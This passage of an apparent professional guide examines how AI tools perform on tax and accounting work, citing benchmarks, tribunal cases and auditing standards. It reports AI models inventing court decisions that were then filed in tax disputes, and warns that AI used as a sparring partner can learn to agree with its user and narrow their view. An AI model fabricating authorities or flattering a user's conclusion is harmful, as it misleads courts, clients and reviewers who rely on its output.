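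Most of the attempted returns contained a calculation error. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash calculated a health insurance credit that depends on how a person's income compares with the official poverty line. It used the 2024 poverty line of $15,060, but the 2024 credit uses the 2023 line of $14,580. It also mixed up the lines of the form, and the wrong credit carried through to the main return. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4 subtracted a $1,212 bank penalty from $1,222 of interest and reported $10. The taxpayer could deduct the penalty, but on a different line.

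The models also made mistakes about eligibility, regularly failing on parts of the child tax credit and the earned income tax credit, which goes to working people on low incomes. Both credits have many conditions about the taxpayer, the child and the household.

### Why the table and the formula disagree

In the United States, people with taxable income under $100,000 must look up their income tax in a table issued by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, instead of calculating it by applying a rate to each slice of income. Most rows of the table cover $50 of income, and everyone in a row with the same filing status pays the same tax.

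The IRS's *Tax and Earned Income Credit Tables* (2025) use the example of a married couple with a joint taxable income of $25,300. For 2025 a couple pays 10% on the first $23,850 and 12% on the next slice, so the formula gives:

$2,385 + 12% × $1,450 = $2,559

The table gives $2,562. The couple's row runs from $25,300 to $25,350, and the IRS calculates the tax for the middle of the row, $25,325:

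$2,385 + 12% × $1,475 = $2,562

A preparer can make the formula match the tax table by first rounding the income to the middle of its row, which is the nearest amount ending in $25 or $75. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Form 1040 Quick Tax Method* gives this instruction, but the models in TaxCalcBench often skipped the step. Claude Opus 4, for example, calculated a tax of $2,789 for a taxpayer whose correct tax was $2,792.

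Bock and colleagues therefore also reported how many returns had every line within $5 of the right answer. This tolerance raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 32% to 52%, mostly because it accepted results from the formula. The tolerance shows how many failures were tiny, but a real return gets no such allowance. The instructions require the figure in the table, so a return that shows $2,559 is wrong even though it is off by only $3. The $5 margin also doesn't cover every use of the formula. For a single person with a taxable income of $60,000, who is in the 22% band, the formula comes out $6 too low.

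A difference of a few dollars on the tax line suggests that the tool used the wrong method, which a single software fix can correct for all clients. A difference of several hundred dollars more likely comes from a wrong credit, a missing form or a mistaken fact.

### Newer models on the same kind of return

The 2025 scores are now mostly outdated. In October 2026, Han, Takashima and colleagues, in *Law and Order*, tested current models on TaxCalcBench cases for the 2025 tax year. They compared models that calculated each return directly with models that wrote a tax program to do the calculation.

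| Model | Calculates directly | Calculates directly, with web search | Writes a program in one pass | Writes a program and corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | Not reported | 62.5% | 95% |

These figures count only returns that were entirely correct. Without web search, the best models did only a little better than Gemini 2.5 Pro had on the 2024 returns, though the comparison is rough because the tax year and test conditions differ. The large gain from web search suggests that many of the failures came from lacking information about the year's rules. Congress made many changes for 2025, including new deductions for tips, overtime, car loan interest and older taxpayers, and a model whose training data mostly predates these changes has to look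 them up.

The last column shows how a language model can help build a tax engine. The model reads the IRS forms and instructions and writes a small piece of code for each box on a form. The researchers run the program on sample returns with known answers, and the model rewrites the code where the results are wrong. They then stop changing the program and test it on new returns. Han and colleagues also proposed a method that repairs the code for one box at a time. It raised the score of an older model, GPT-5.5, from 17.5% to 95%, but did worse than ordinary debugging for three of the four models in the table.

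A score of 100% doesn't prove that a program is right for every taxpayer. The sample returns used for corrections covered 93% of the boxes but only 44% of the branches, the points where the rules treat taxpayers differently. An error in a rarely used branch could go unnoticed until a client's return uses that branch. The paper gives the number of test returns as 51, but its percentages fit 50 returns for direct calculation and 40 for the programs.

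An error in a tax program repeats on every return it affects. When GPT-5.5 wrote a program for 2024 returns, it got the refund line wrong, so every return with a refund was wrong. Human programmers make such mistakes too. Han and colleagues compared 50 boxes written by Claude Opus 5.5 with the reference code and found seven that behaved differently. Six of these were the model's errors, and the seventh was an error in the reference code, which gave some widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 where the IRS instructions specify $200,000. A firm needs to test the program before the filing season and after every change, but it doesn't need a person to redo the arithmetic on each return.

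### A correct calculation from a wrong fact

At present, the safest approach is to have a language model read documents and draft questions, and a tested engine calculate the tax. This removes most calculation errors but doesn't catch wrong inputs, because the engine uses whatever someone enters.

Suppose Maria, a divorced office manager, earned $60,000 in wages in 2025 and has a 15-year-old son. He lived with her until the end of April, then moved permanently to his father's house. To count as her qualifying child, he must generally have lived with her for more than half the year, but he spent only 120 nights at her home. An AI tool prepares her return from her wage statement and last year's return, and copies the answer that her son lives with her. The engine then calculates the first column below from that wrong answer, with no arithmetic errors.

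| | Son entered as living with Maria | Correct facts |
|---|---|---|
| Filing status | Head of household | Single |
| Standard deduction | $23,625 | $15,750 |
| Taxable income | $36,375 | $44,250 |
| Tax from the table | $4,025 | $5,075 |
| Child tax credit | $2,200 | None |
| Tax for the year | $1,825 | $5,075 |

Maria's tax is $3,250 too low. Recalculating the return would not reveal the error, and a reviewer might be reassured because the return looks consistent with the previous year's. The error would probably come to light if the father also claimed the boy, since the IRS notices when two returns claim the same child. According to the IRS's *Your Federal Income Tax* (2025), the form's section on dependants now has new questions that help the IRS decide who qualifies for credits.

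A reviewer could find the mistake by asking Maria where her son slept during the year, but would also need to ask why he left in May, because the same wage statement and date can lead to three different returns. If he went to boarding school and still had his home with Maria, the law would usually treat the absence as temporary and count him as living with her. If he moved to his father's, the father may be able to sign a form that lets Maria claim the child tax credit, though not head of household status.

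Elections, which are choices the law gives the taxpayer, cause similar trouble. For example, a married couple can file jointly or separately, and a business can deduct the cost of a machine at once or over several years. An engine can correctly calculate and compare this year's tax under both options, but its comparison leaves out that the owner expects much higher profits next year and would do better to save the deduction. Some elections are difficult to reverse after filing, so the reviewer should confirm that the client made the choice shown on the return.

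### Asking for missing facts

TaxCalcBench gave the models all the facts, but clients rarely do. *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab research group, tests whether an AI agent notices what is missing. Each of its 55 invented cases for 2025 starts with only some of the facts. The agent can read IRS guidance, fill in a workbook and question a simulated taxpayer. The taxpayer answers only what the agent asks, so an agent that doesn't ask about the taxpayer's son won't learn that he moved out.

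Claude Opus 5.5 did best on the strictest measure, getting every key field correct in 64.0% of cases. Claude Fable 5.1 most often reached the right final result, in 81.8% of cases. Because it got every key field right in at most 64.0% of cases, at least a sixth of its returns had the right final result but a wrong figure in a key field. A reviewer who compares only the refund with her own estimate would pass those returns. The wrong figure may matter later, for example if next year's return carries it forward.

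The stronger models made most of their remaining errors on a few topics. Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was more than five times its average. A firm that knew its own tool had this weakness could have someone check every medical deduction and spend less time on wages. The paper on TaxLab is still under review. Its simulated taxpayer answers each question precisely, which makes the work easier than dealing with a client who has forgotten the details.

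AI tools make more errors when they also have to read the source documents. The AI data company micro1 tested models on preparing a complete Form 1040 from source documents. They got the source data right about half the time and the final values about one time in five. micro1 sells services to AI developers, so independent confirmation would be useful, but the drop in accuracy is consistent with how a return is built, since later figures depend on earlier ones. It also suggests checking the source data first. Comparing each wage, interest and pension figure with its source document takes a few minutes and keeps errors in those figures from carrying through the return.

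### Finding and applying the law

An AI tool can make an error by copying a figure from a genuine source that has gone out of date. In *Indexed Tax Tables and QCD Limits for 2025*, a page from the charitable-giving software company PG Calc, a single woman with an income of $110,000 takes a standard deduction of $15,000. That was the right amount for 2025 until July, when Congress raised it to $15,750. A tool that copied the old deduction would overstate her tax by $165. Checking the citation would not reveal the error, because the page is real, comes from a respectable company and covers the right tax year. A reviewer has to check the figure against the latest IRS publication.

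Business tax usually requires more research. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, updated its *Tax Agent Bench* in September 2026. The benchmark has 193 private questions written by tax professionals, mostly about US corporate tax. The AI agents being tested can search the web, look up statutes and regulations, and use a calculator. Another language model marks each answer against a list of requirements, and an answer that misses an essential requirement scores zero.

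| Type of question | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and calculations | 88.0% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Finding the rule and its source | 81.3% | GLM 5.3 |
| Applying rules to a set of facts | 79.3% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Forms and filings | 73.2% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Disputes and precedents | 71.1% | GLM 5.3 |

The models had a calculator, and calculation was the easiest category for nearly all of them. Scores for finding the right rule ranged from 44.2% for GPT-5.5 to 81.3% for GLM 5.3, so a firm can't assume that one well-known model is as good at tax research as another. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest overall score, 77.6%, but met every requirement on only 49.2% of questions. Vals AI concludes that the typical answer earns most of the marks but omits something required.

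Omissions like these are hard to see in a long answer. The experts' reference answers averaged 601 words, while those from the three best models averaged more than 2,300. Only one of 18 models met every requirement on a published question about how New York and California treat a partner's credit for tax the partnership has paid. Eleven scored zero because they missed the same essential point, about partners with credits from more than one business. A reviewer who asked a second model would often have received an answer with the same gap. She is better off listing the required points before she reads the answer.

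*TaxPraBen* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that models were worse at applying tax knowledge than at remembering or understanding it. It tested 19 models, many of them now old, on Chinese tax practice, and all of them struggled with questions that required reasoning and calculation. Some tax questions have no settled answer, so an experienced adviser has to judge how strong the client's position is.

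### Invented authorities in tax disputes

In law, an authority is a statute, regulation or earlier decision that supports an argument. A language model can generate the name, date and summary of a court decision that doesn't exist, and several of these false authorities have appeared in tax tribunal cases.

The best-known British example is *Harber v HMRC*, which the First-tier Tribunal decided in December 2023. Felicity Harber, who had no lawyer, appealed against a penalty of about £3,265 from HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, for failing to report a taxable gain on a property. She gave the tribunal summaries of nine earlier decisions in which taxpayers had won with similar excuses. She said they came from a friend in a solicitor's office. Neither HMRC's representative nor the tribunal could find any of the decisions, and the tribunal concluded that AI had generated all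 nine. The tribunal accepted that Harber hadn't known this and didn't know how to check. She lost because her excuse for not reporting the gain was not good enough. The tribunal also said that invented judgments cause harm by wasting its time and public money.

In *HMRC v Gunnarsson* (2025), a dispute over pandemic support payments for self-employed people, Marc Gunnarsson also represented himself. He had used AI to help prepare his written argument, which cited tribunal decisions that did not exist. The Upper Tribunal did not consider him highly culpable, partly because he had no legal training and did not owe a lawyer's duties to the tribunal, but it warned that it might take a serious view in other cases.

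Professionals get less sympathy. In *Delano Crossing 2016, LLC v. County of Wright* (2025), a Minnesota property tax case, the county's attorney filed a brief that cited five non-existent decisions. The attorney acknowledged that AI had generated them. The Minnesota Tax Court referred the matter to the state board that disciplines lawyers. The invented cases came from the government's side, so a taxpayer's adviser should look up the other side's authorities as well as her own.

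Software can catch many false citations before a person sees them. In Tax Agent Bench, models made about 800 requests to the legal database for citations it could not match, most often for a regulation number that doesn't exist in that form. A tool connected to such a database gets an error message, while one without it may keep writing. The database can confirm only that an authority exists. The reviewer still has to read the cited passage, check that it supports the tool's sentence, and check that a higher court hasn't overturned the decision.

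## Which accounting decisions need expert judgement

A reviewer can look up a court decision to see whether it exists, but it is harder to decide whether the case is close enough to her client's situation to rely on, and two competent advisers may disagree. Accountants call this kind of decision professional judgement. Some also use the term for any work they prefer to do themselves, so a firm deciding what to give an AI tool needs a narrower definition.

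### What professional judgement is

Auditing standards define professional judgement as the use of relevant training, knowledge and experience to make informed decisions about what to do in the circumstances of an audit, within auditing, accounting and ethical standards. The FRC's *Professional Judgement Guidance* (2022) uses this definition and adds that there is no precise formula for good judgement. *Documenting significant professional judgements in an ISA (UK) audit*, from ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, compares an auditor with a doctor choosing a treatment, since both need training and the facts of the case.

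Splitting the Northgate contract evenly over twelve months is a calculation with one right answer. Applying a rule also requires someone to check that the facts meet its conditions. Once Maria's preparer knows that her son moved out for good after 120 nights, the half-year rule gives the answer. Judgement is needed when a rule depends on a word such as "probable" or "significant" and the facts support more than one conclusion. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland (ICAS) developed a framework for making and documenting judgements because accounting standards increasingly set out principles instead of detailed rules, according to IAS Plus's *ICAS publishes new professional judgement framework* (2016).

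Seniority is a poor substitute for relevant knowledge. In one of the FRC's examples, a manager asks for experienced auditors because the client has made several complex acquisitions, but he doesn't ask for experience of that kind of business. The firm sends him experienced generalists and moves junior staff who knew the client off the team, which leaves the team less able to challenge the client's directors. In another example, a trainee notices that a government department's last grant payment of the year was three times the monthly average. He tells his manager, even though the payment meets every condition in the grant agreement. The manager knows that the department wants to avoid underspending its budget but is likely to do so, so they agree to investigate.

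Accounting judgements have no definitive answer to be checked against, so professional bodies assess how the person reached them. The Center for Audit Quality's *Professional Judgment Resource* (2019), a guide for auditors from a US body, says a judgement should rest on the facts available at the time, follow the standards, consider reasonable alternatives and take account of uncertainty. A sound judgement can therefore still turn out badly, and a correct output from an AI tool isn't enough to show that the reasoning met these criteria.

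### When expert review matters most

Accounting decisions most need an expert when they depend on facts that are not in the file, such as what a director intends to do next month.

Expert review also matters more when the accounting standard allows several defensible answers. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, measured how much professionals disagree when they value companies, a more speculative task than bookkeeping. They graded 137 financial models that working analysts had built for 65 companies, using another analyst's model of the same company as the answer key. In the median comparison, a third of the figures agreed within normal tolerances. The analysts agreed most often on the risk-free interest rate (66% of comparisons), which they can largely read from the market. They agreed least often on the overall rate for converting future cash into today's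 value (13%), which combines several estimates. A reviewer therefore shouldn't reject a tool's figure just because she would have chosen a different one. But disagreement doesn't make every answer defensible, and some of the analysts may have been wrong.

The third reason for expert review is that some accounting decisions cannot be checked against an independent record. A bank statement shows whether a payment left the account, but no document can yet show whether a customer will return goods next spring.

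Finally, a mistake may be material or hard to reverse. Unlike the other reasons, this one doesn't create a need for expert judgement on its own. If a supplier appears to have changed its bank details, the change needs to be checked every time, because paying the wrong account could be disastrous. But the checker doesn't need to be an accountant, since any careful person can phone the supplier on a known number.

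These criteria apply better to individual decisions than to whole areas of work. In *When the draft becomes the truth*, Cooke (2026), an AI consultant to accountants, separates low-judgement work such as emails and agendas from high-judgement work such as tax positions and recording revenue. This is a reasonable starting point, but recording most of a shop's revenue requires no judgement because the sales are simple. The table applies the four criteria to five decisions at the imaginary joinery company and similar businesses.

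| Decision | Depends on facts outside the file? | Several defensible answers? | Can a record settle it? | Costly or hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly software subscription | Rarely | No | Yes, the invoice | No |
| Repair or improvement | Often | Sometimes | Partly, by inspection | If the amount is large |
| Revenue with a refund right | Often | Yes | Only after the return period | If the contract is large |
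| Going concern | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uncertain tax position | Often | Yes | Only if the authority or a court rules on it | Often |

### A subscription and a new motor

A joinery company pays £60 a month for design software. An AI tool can recognise each payment, attach the invoice and post it to the same account as last month. An accountant needs to confirm the account once, find out who uses the software and then check only exceptions. A £720 payment, for example, probably means the company has switched to annual billing and needs to record a prepayment. Comparing each payment with the previous month's would catch most mistakes, but not a subscription that nobody cancelled after the designer left.

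Northgate then fits a new motor to a saw for £4,000. A tool can read the invoice, find the saw in the equipment list and collect earlier bills for the same machine. The accountant must find out what was wrong with the old motor and what the saw can do now. The work may be a repair if the saw runs as it did before, but it is usually an improvement if the saw can now cut much thicker timber. The tax treatment may differ from the accounting treatment. Under US tax rules, replacing a major component can count as an improvement even if the machine works no better than it did originally.

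Talking to the engineer or visiting the workshop could expose a mistake. A tool can help by drafting the questions. If the engineer's answer is clear, the decision may need no more judgement than the subscription did.

### Revenue that a customer can reclaim

In December the joinery company delivers 100 tables to a shop for £400 each. Each table cost £250 to make, and the shop can return any of them for a full refund until 31 March. Under international accounting rules, the company can't count money it expects to refund as revenue. It must estimate the returns and limit its revenue to an amount it is unlikely to have to reverse later.

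| | No returns expected | 8 returns expected | 20 returns expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | £40,000 | £36,800 | £32,000 |
| Cost of tables sold | £25,000 | £23,000 | £20,000 |
| Profit | £15,000 | £13,800 | £12,000 |
| Refunds owed | £0 | £3,200 | £8,000 |

A tool can find the refund clause, calculate past return rates and produce all three columns. But past orders won't show that the shop has just lost its biggest customer, or that a salesman verbally agreed to take tables back until June, so the accountant has to ask both the shop and the salesman. Past returns might support any estimate between 6 and 10 tables, but an estimate of zero would be hard to defend unless the company had good evidence that this shop never returns anything.

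The same contract can need expert judgement in one report and very little in another. If the company reports to its bank in January, somebody has to estimate the returns, and a bad estimate will become clear once the actual returns are known. If the company finishes its annual accounts in May, the original return period has ended and most of the uncertainty has gone.

### Whether a company can keep going

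Companies normally prepare accounts on the going-concern basis, which assumes they will stay in business. If events cast significant doubt on this, the company may have to disclose a material uncertainty. Lenders and suppliers take these warnings seriously, so an unwarranted one can damage a healthy company. Creditors can lose a lot of money if a company fails to give a warning when it should.

The FRC gives the example of an events company recovering from the pandemic, with accounts for the year to March 2022. Several plausible forecasts show it needing extra cash in October. Its bank loans run until December, and the bank has agreed informally to renew them for two years. Two shareholders have said in writing that they are willing to help, as they have before, but refuse to sign a binding agreement. The directors conclude that there is no material uncertainty.

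An AI tool could extract the renewal dates, rerun the forecast with slower sales and point out that the shareholders' letter isn't a guarantee. The audit partner must find out whether the shareholders would pay and whether the bank will sign. She brings in two specialists. One confirms that the forecast is mechanically accurate and its assumptions are reasonable. The other reports that lenders are losing interest in the sector and that the bank's own finances have worsened slightly. The forecast doesn't settle the question, because the doubt is about what the bank and the shareholders will do.

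The partner accepts the going-concern basis but doubts that the company can leave out a warning. The FRC leaves her final decision open. If the company left out the warning and ran out of cash in October, the mistake would be obvious, but if it survived, nobody could tell whether leaving it out had been right or merely lucky.

A tool may estimate the probability that a company will fail, for example at 15%. *Are Foundation Models Useful for Bankruptcy Prediction?* (2025) found that language models' own estimates of bankruptcy risk were poorly calibrated and clustered around a few values. Newer models may do better, but the partner would still have to check the tool's scores against actual failures and question the directors' figures. For financial periods starting from 15 December 2026, a revised international standard requires auditors to consider whether management's judgements on going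 concern show bias, according to *Professional Skepticism*, a page from the international auditing standards board (IAASB).

### A tax position that may not hold

The joinery company pays £100,000 to settle a dispute with a former co-owner and wants to deduct it from taxable profit. At a tax rate of 25%, the deduction would save £25,000 in tax. The company could usually deduct a payment for unpaid sales commission, but usually not one that ended a claim to part of the company. The settlement agreement covers "all claims" without dividing the payment between them.

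A tool can collect the relevant cases, set out the arguments on both sides and list the facts the courts relied on. The adviser must read the solicitors' letters and talk to the owner to find out what the two sides were really arguing about. She also needs to know whether the owner would pay for a dispute with the tax authority.

Her estimate of the odds affects the accounts as well as the tax return. International accounting rules require a company to assume that the tax authority will examine the position and know all the facts, so the company can't rely on a low chance of investigation. If the authority is more likely than not to accept the deduction, the company records the full £25,000 saving. If acceptance is unlikely and the outcome is all or nothing, it normally records none. Moving the estimate from 55% to 45% therefore changes the tax charge by £25,000. A tool with badly calibrated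 probabilities could change the amount recorded even if it made no error of law.

An investigation could expose a mistake several years later, after the people who remember the dispute have left. If nobody investigates, the company never finds out whether its position was right.

### What accountants hand over to AI

ICAS commissioned a year-long study of generative AI and professional judgement from researchers at two English business schools. They surveyed more than 200 accountants, held 50 in-depth interviews and followed four cases at Beever and Struthers, a mid-sized UK firm that is now part of Menzies. ICAS (2026) reports that 53% of respondents used AI for writing emails and editing text, 46% for summarising meetings or documents and 33% for spreadsheets and other software. AI speeded up tasks for 74% of respondents, but only 22% said it had substantially increased the amount of work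 they did overall. Some of the difference may come from accountants who save a few minutes on each email, or who spend the time they save on checking.

The four cases were closer to real judgements. *AI in accountancy* (Herman, 2026) reports that the researchers followed four people for six months as they used AI for corporate finance research, comparisons in internal audit, extracting company filings and reviewing board minutes to plan an audit. *Generative AI and Professional Judgement*, an earlier paper by members of the research team (Chai, Nicholson and colleagues), found that accountants used AI as a "sparring partner" on structured, less risky tasks and mostly did complex or risky ones themselves.

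The study shows how accountants at one firm used AI and what worried them, with 72% concerned about errors or wrong decisions. ICAS announced the results under the headline that AI can't replace human judgement in accounting, which goes further than the evidence. The accountants did most of the risky work themselves, so the study can't show how well AI would have done it. ICAS also represents accountants, who have an interest in that conclusion.

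### Whether models reason well enough

AI models have improved quickly and human experts often disagree, so a firm might question whether to prefer a partner's opinion on a refund contract to a model's. Whether it should depends on what the partner contributes.

Lu and colleagues had 24 AI models build complete valuations and scored 55 people on the same task. They checked the mechanical parts for exact answers and compared the figures that depend on judgement with the range professionals use. Senior analysts averaged 88.3 out of 100, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 53.4, ahead of 3 of the 18 junior analysts and none of the 12 seniors. Every model did better at the mechanics than at the judgement, with a median gap of 26 points, compared with 3.6 for senior analysts. Extra training on similar tasks improved the models' valuations but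 did not close the gap.

This is good evidence that a well-built spreadsheet is not a sign of good judgement. It is weaker evidence about future models, since newer ones than those tested have already come out. The scoring also favours conventional answers, so a model could do well by choosing a typical figure without understanding the company.

The partner may also have better access to facts. Even a model that reasons very well about the events company lacks information about what its shareholders will do. The University of Manchester's *Helping accountants use generative AI responsibly and effectively* describes client meetings and site visits as vital to professional judgement, and warns that AI summaries can lose context. This gap will narrow as firms connect AI tools to emails and let the tools question clients. Somebody must still decide whether to believe the client's answers, since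 a director who wants to avoid a warning in the accounts has a reason to sound confident.

People have less of an advantage in consistency. In 14 comparisons of share valuations based on the same year's data, Lu and colleagues found no two analysts within 10% of each other. A firm could plausibly treat its clients more alike by giving one model a written policy than by leaving the decision to ten partners. But models vary too. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model identified the legal issues and citations in 50 court judgments twice. A tax-law expert found that the two runs agreed with each other only about as well as the model agreed with human experts. That comparison included invented citations that the researchers' filter would normally remove, so the filtered results would probably have matched better. A firm can run a similar test by giving its tool the same refund contract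 several times with the client's name and the order of the documents changed. Even a consistent tool can repeat one mistake for every client, which ten partners are less likely to do.

Lastly, the partner must make the decision because she has the authority to, although that authority doesn't make her more likely to be right. The FRC allows auditors to use an expert's information but not to delegate the judgement to the expert, and it would be odd to let them delegate more to a tool than to a human specialist. In the going-concern example, the directors press the partner to drop her doubts to meet their deadline. She consults her firm's ethics team, which tells her to discuss her conclusion with the firm's technical specialists. A model can help her prepare for that discussion, but she is the one who can refuse to sign.

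### Where AI notices what people miss

People skip documents when they are tired and tend to see what they expect. The FRC's example of a going-concern review starts with a new partner questioning a company that her predecessor had passed, and the FRC praises her for not simply following last year's conclusion. A tool that reads every set of board minutes could flag the same concern even if the partner had not changed.

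There is some direct evidence that AI can help people find errors or consider other explanations. The AI-written tax program that Han and colleagues tested helped expose an error in their reference code. In a September 2025 test of three chatbots, ICAEW's *Testing Gen AI platforms* found that Grok suggested alternative explanations for changes in a company's accounts and what they might mean for audit risk. None of the three rounded all the percentage changes correctly, and none assessed risk as a human auditor would. These examples don't show how often AI catches something a competent reviewer would have missed. A firm could find out by having its reviewers write down their concerns before they see the tool's list.

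Finding alternative conclusions is a promising use for AI because it doesn't require the tool to be right. The FRC advises auditors to consider the case for conclusions other than the one they are leaning towards. Cooke suggests asking AI for the strongest counterarguments and the evidence that would be needed to answer them. For the settlement payment, a tool might prompt the accountant to check whether the former co-owner gave up any shares, which is useful to know even if the answer is no.

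AI is less useful as a sparring partner if it has learned to agree with its user. *Understanding the Impact of Generative AI on Professional Judgement* (Chai, Nicholson and colleagues, 2025) describes "AI-mediated feedback loops" as well as sparring, and Herman reports a warning from the ICAS study that AI can pick up a person's habits and biases and narrow their view. An accountant who wants the tool to challenge her should give it the facts before her conclusion.

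### Routine work labelled as judgement

The formal definition of professional judgement covers every informed decision about what to do in an audit, including how to staff it, so it can justify keeping almost any decision with human experts. The FRC therefore doesn't expect a formal process for each decision. It suggests considering how complex and important the decision is, whether the auditor has made similar ones and whether there are direct precedents.

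Accountants have reasons to apply the term "expert judgement" too broadly. A firm that bills by the hour earns more from careful review of simple work, and people are reluctant to call their own skills routine. If a firm has 150 clients with 20 recurring payments each per month, and a reviewer spends one minute on every payment, the review takes 50 hours a month. She could spend that time asking clients about refund promises and visiting their workshops. A firm may want people to keep some routine work so that trainees can learn from it, but it should say that training is the reason.

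A firm can test which decisions need expert judgement by having two accountants independently classify the same 100 old repair invoices, using only the documents, and note every question they would need to ask. If they agree on 85 without asking anything, the firm can probably write down the rule they used and let a tool apply it, with occasional checks. Their questions about the other 15 are the ones the tool should ask before an accountant decides. If the two disagree about something they could have looked up, the firm needs a better procedure rather than expert judgement.

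Firms can also use a fixed rule to remove the need for small judgements. Many companies treat every purchase below a set amount, say £500, as an expense, however long the item will last. A £90 drill may work for ten years, but the company still records it as an expense because the amount is too small to be material.

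## Who is responsible for work done by an AI tool

Someone is responsible for the result whether an accountant makes a decision or leaves it to an AI tool. Being responsible can mean having the job of doing the work properly, being accountable to a regulator or professional body that can punish poor conduct, or being legally liable to compensate a client for a loss. One person often has all three responsibilities, but arguments about who is to blame for an AI error tend to confuse them.

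### One wrong return

Suppose Maria had paid a CPA at a small firm to prepare her return. Her son moved to his father's house in April, but the firm's AI tool, licensed from a vendor, copied last year's answer about where he lived. The CPA saw that the draft resembled the previous return and signed it. The return understated Maria's tax by $3,250.

The tool did most of the work, but the CPA was responsible for finding out where the son slept. The firm's owners were responsible for choosing a suitable tool and giving staff the time and a procedure to check it. The vendor had to build software that works as described. A tool that carries forward an old answer without marking it as unconfirmed is poorly designed.

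The CPA is accountable to the IRS and to the state board that licenses her, while the tool's vendor has no professional licence. US law requires paid preparers to make specific checks before they claim head of household status or the child tax credit for a client, and Maria's return claimed both. Preparers must ask about the facts and record the answers, and the penalty is more than $600 for each failure.

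Maria has to pay the unpaid $3,250 with interest, because a taxpayer owes the tax no matter who prepared the return. If the IRS finds that she was negligent, it can add a penalty of 20%, or $650. She can sue the firm, but a US court would not usually make it cover the $3,250, because she would have owed that on a correct return too. Her claim would cover any penalty, the cost of correcting the return and, in some states, the interest. The firm could then try to recover its losses from the vendor under their contract.

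Small changes to the facts show that these burdens are distinct. If Maria had told the CPA that her son still lived with her, and nothing suggested otherwise, the CPA could generally have relied on her answer. If the vendor's engine had used the wrong year's tax bands, the vendor would have made the mistake, but Maria would still hold the firm that signed the return responsible. If a colleague had noticed the error before filing, the CPA would still have done her job badly, but nobody would face a penalty or a claim.

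### Rules for auditors

Auditors in most countries follow international standards or national versions of them. ISQM 1 covers how a firm manages the quality of all its work. It requires the firm to obtain or develop appropriate technology, maintain it and use it properly, and this duty also covers technology from outside suppliers. ISA 220 covers a single audit and gives the engagement partner, who leads the audit, overall responsibility for its quality. The partner must supervise the team and review its working papers on significant matters and judgements, but doesn't have to read every paper in the file.

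The current versions of both standards date from 2020, before most auditors had used a language model. Their rules on technology also apply to AI, and ISA 220 already warned of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Jones explains in *The risks and rewards of AI* that the FRC's 2026 guidance leaves the firm and the partner fully responsible under the UK versions of the standards.

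In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets binding standards for audits of listed companies. Its supervision standard makes the engagement partner responsible for the audit, though other team members can help supervise. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve the PCAOB's rules. In August 2024 it approved new PCAOB standards on auditors' general responsibilities and on technology-assisted analysis, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*.

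Technology-assisted analysis means using software to examine electronic data, for example by matching every sale in the year with a payment. The auditor must consider whether the data is reliable. If she uses the analysis to pick out items for investigation, she must also consider whether those items reveal an error, a weak control or a risk she had overlooked. If a tool flags 400 unusual payments, therefore, she can't simply file the list.

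QC 1000, the PCAOB's counterpart to ISQM 1, takes effect on 15 December 2026. The PCAOB (2025) postponed it by a year to give firms more time. The PCAOB (2026) then adopted amendments in September, and the SEC approved them on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The December date still stands (Prickett, 2026, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*). Firms follow the PCAOB's older quality control standards until then.

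Under one amendment, a firm that finds a deficiency in one audit will have to look for similar ones in its other audits only if the deficiency left, or could leave, the auditors with too little evidence or a wrong conclusion. This matters a good deal for software, which can repeat a mistake in every audit that uses it. Suppose a firm used a tool on 40 audits, then found in one of them that it reads only the first page of each contract. The unread pages could easily contain a refund clause, so the firm would probably have to check the other 39 audits. It would not have to check them if the tool had only put the wrong heading on a schedule.

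These rules may change again. When the PCAOB asked for views on its strategy in 2026, board member George Botic invited comments on updating audit standards for AI, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*.

### Ethics codes and a draft written with AI

Ethics codes apply to accountants in every kind of work. The main model is the international code from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which binds accountants whose professional body has adopted it. Barbour explains in *Ethical use of AI* that changes to the code on technology took effect in December 2024 and that ICAS included them in its own 2025 code. An accountant who wants to use a tool's output must now decide whether it is appropriate for the purpose. The factors include how much she will rely on the output, whether anyone has tested the tool for that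 purpose, and whether she or an expert she knows can understand and explain it.

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) takes a similar approach. Its code requires members to accept only work they can do competently and with due care. Journal of Accountancy's *Accounting ethics in the age of AI*, by a member of the AICPA's ethics staff, applies this rule to AI and holds members responsible for the final product whether they built the tool or bought it. According to *TQA Section 400.02* (2026), an AICPA question-and-answer document on using the output of technology, members must use professional judgement to decide whether an output suits its intended purpose. The document is "nonauthoritative", so it doesn't bind members as the code does, but a lawyer could still ask a member why she ignored it.

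CCAB represents five professional bodies in the United Kingdom and Ireland, including ICAEW and ICAS. Its *Draft statement to the accountancy profession* (2026) reminds accountants that they "cannot abdicate responsibility" for what their AI tools produce, and warns them not to associate themselves "recklessly" with output that nobody has adequately validated. Accountants may give tasks to an AI agent, but they remain responsible for the outcome and should set limits on what it can do, monitor it and be able to stop it.

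The draft also identifies a risk for auditors whose AI agents act for a client. An auditor must not make management's decisions, because she would then be auditing her own choices. An agent that approves a client's payments could put her in that position even if no person at the audit firm approved them.

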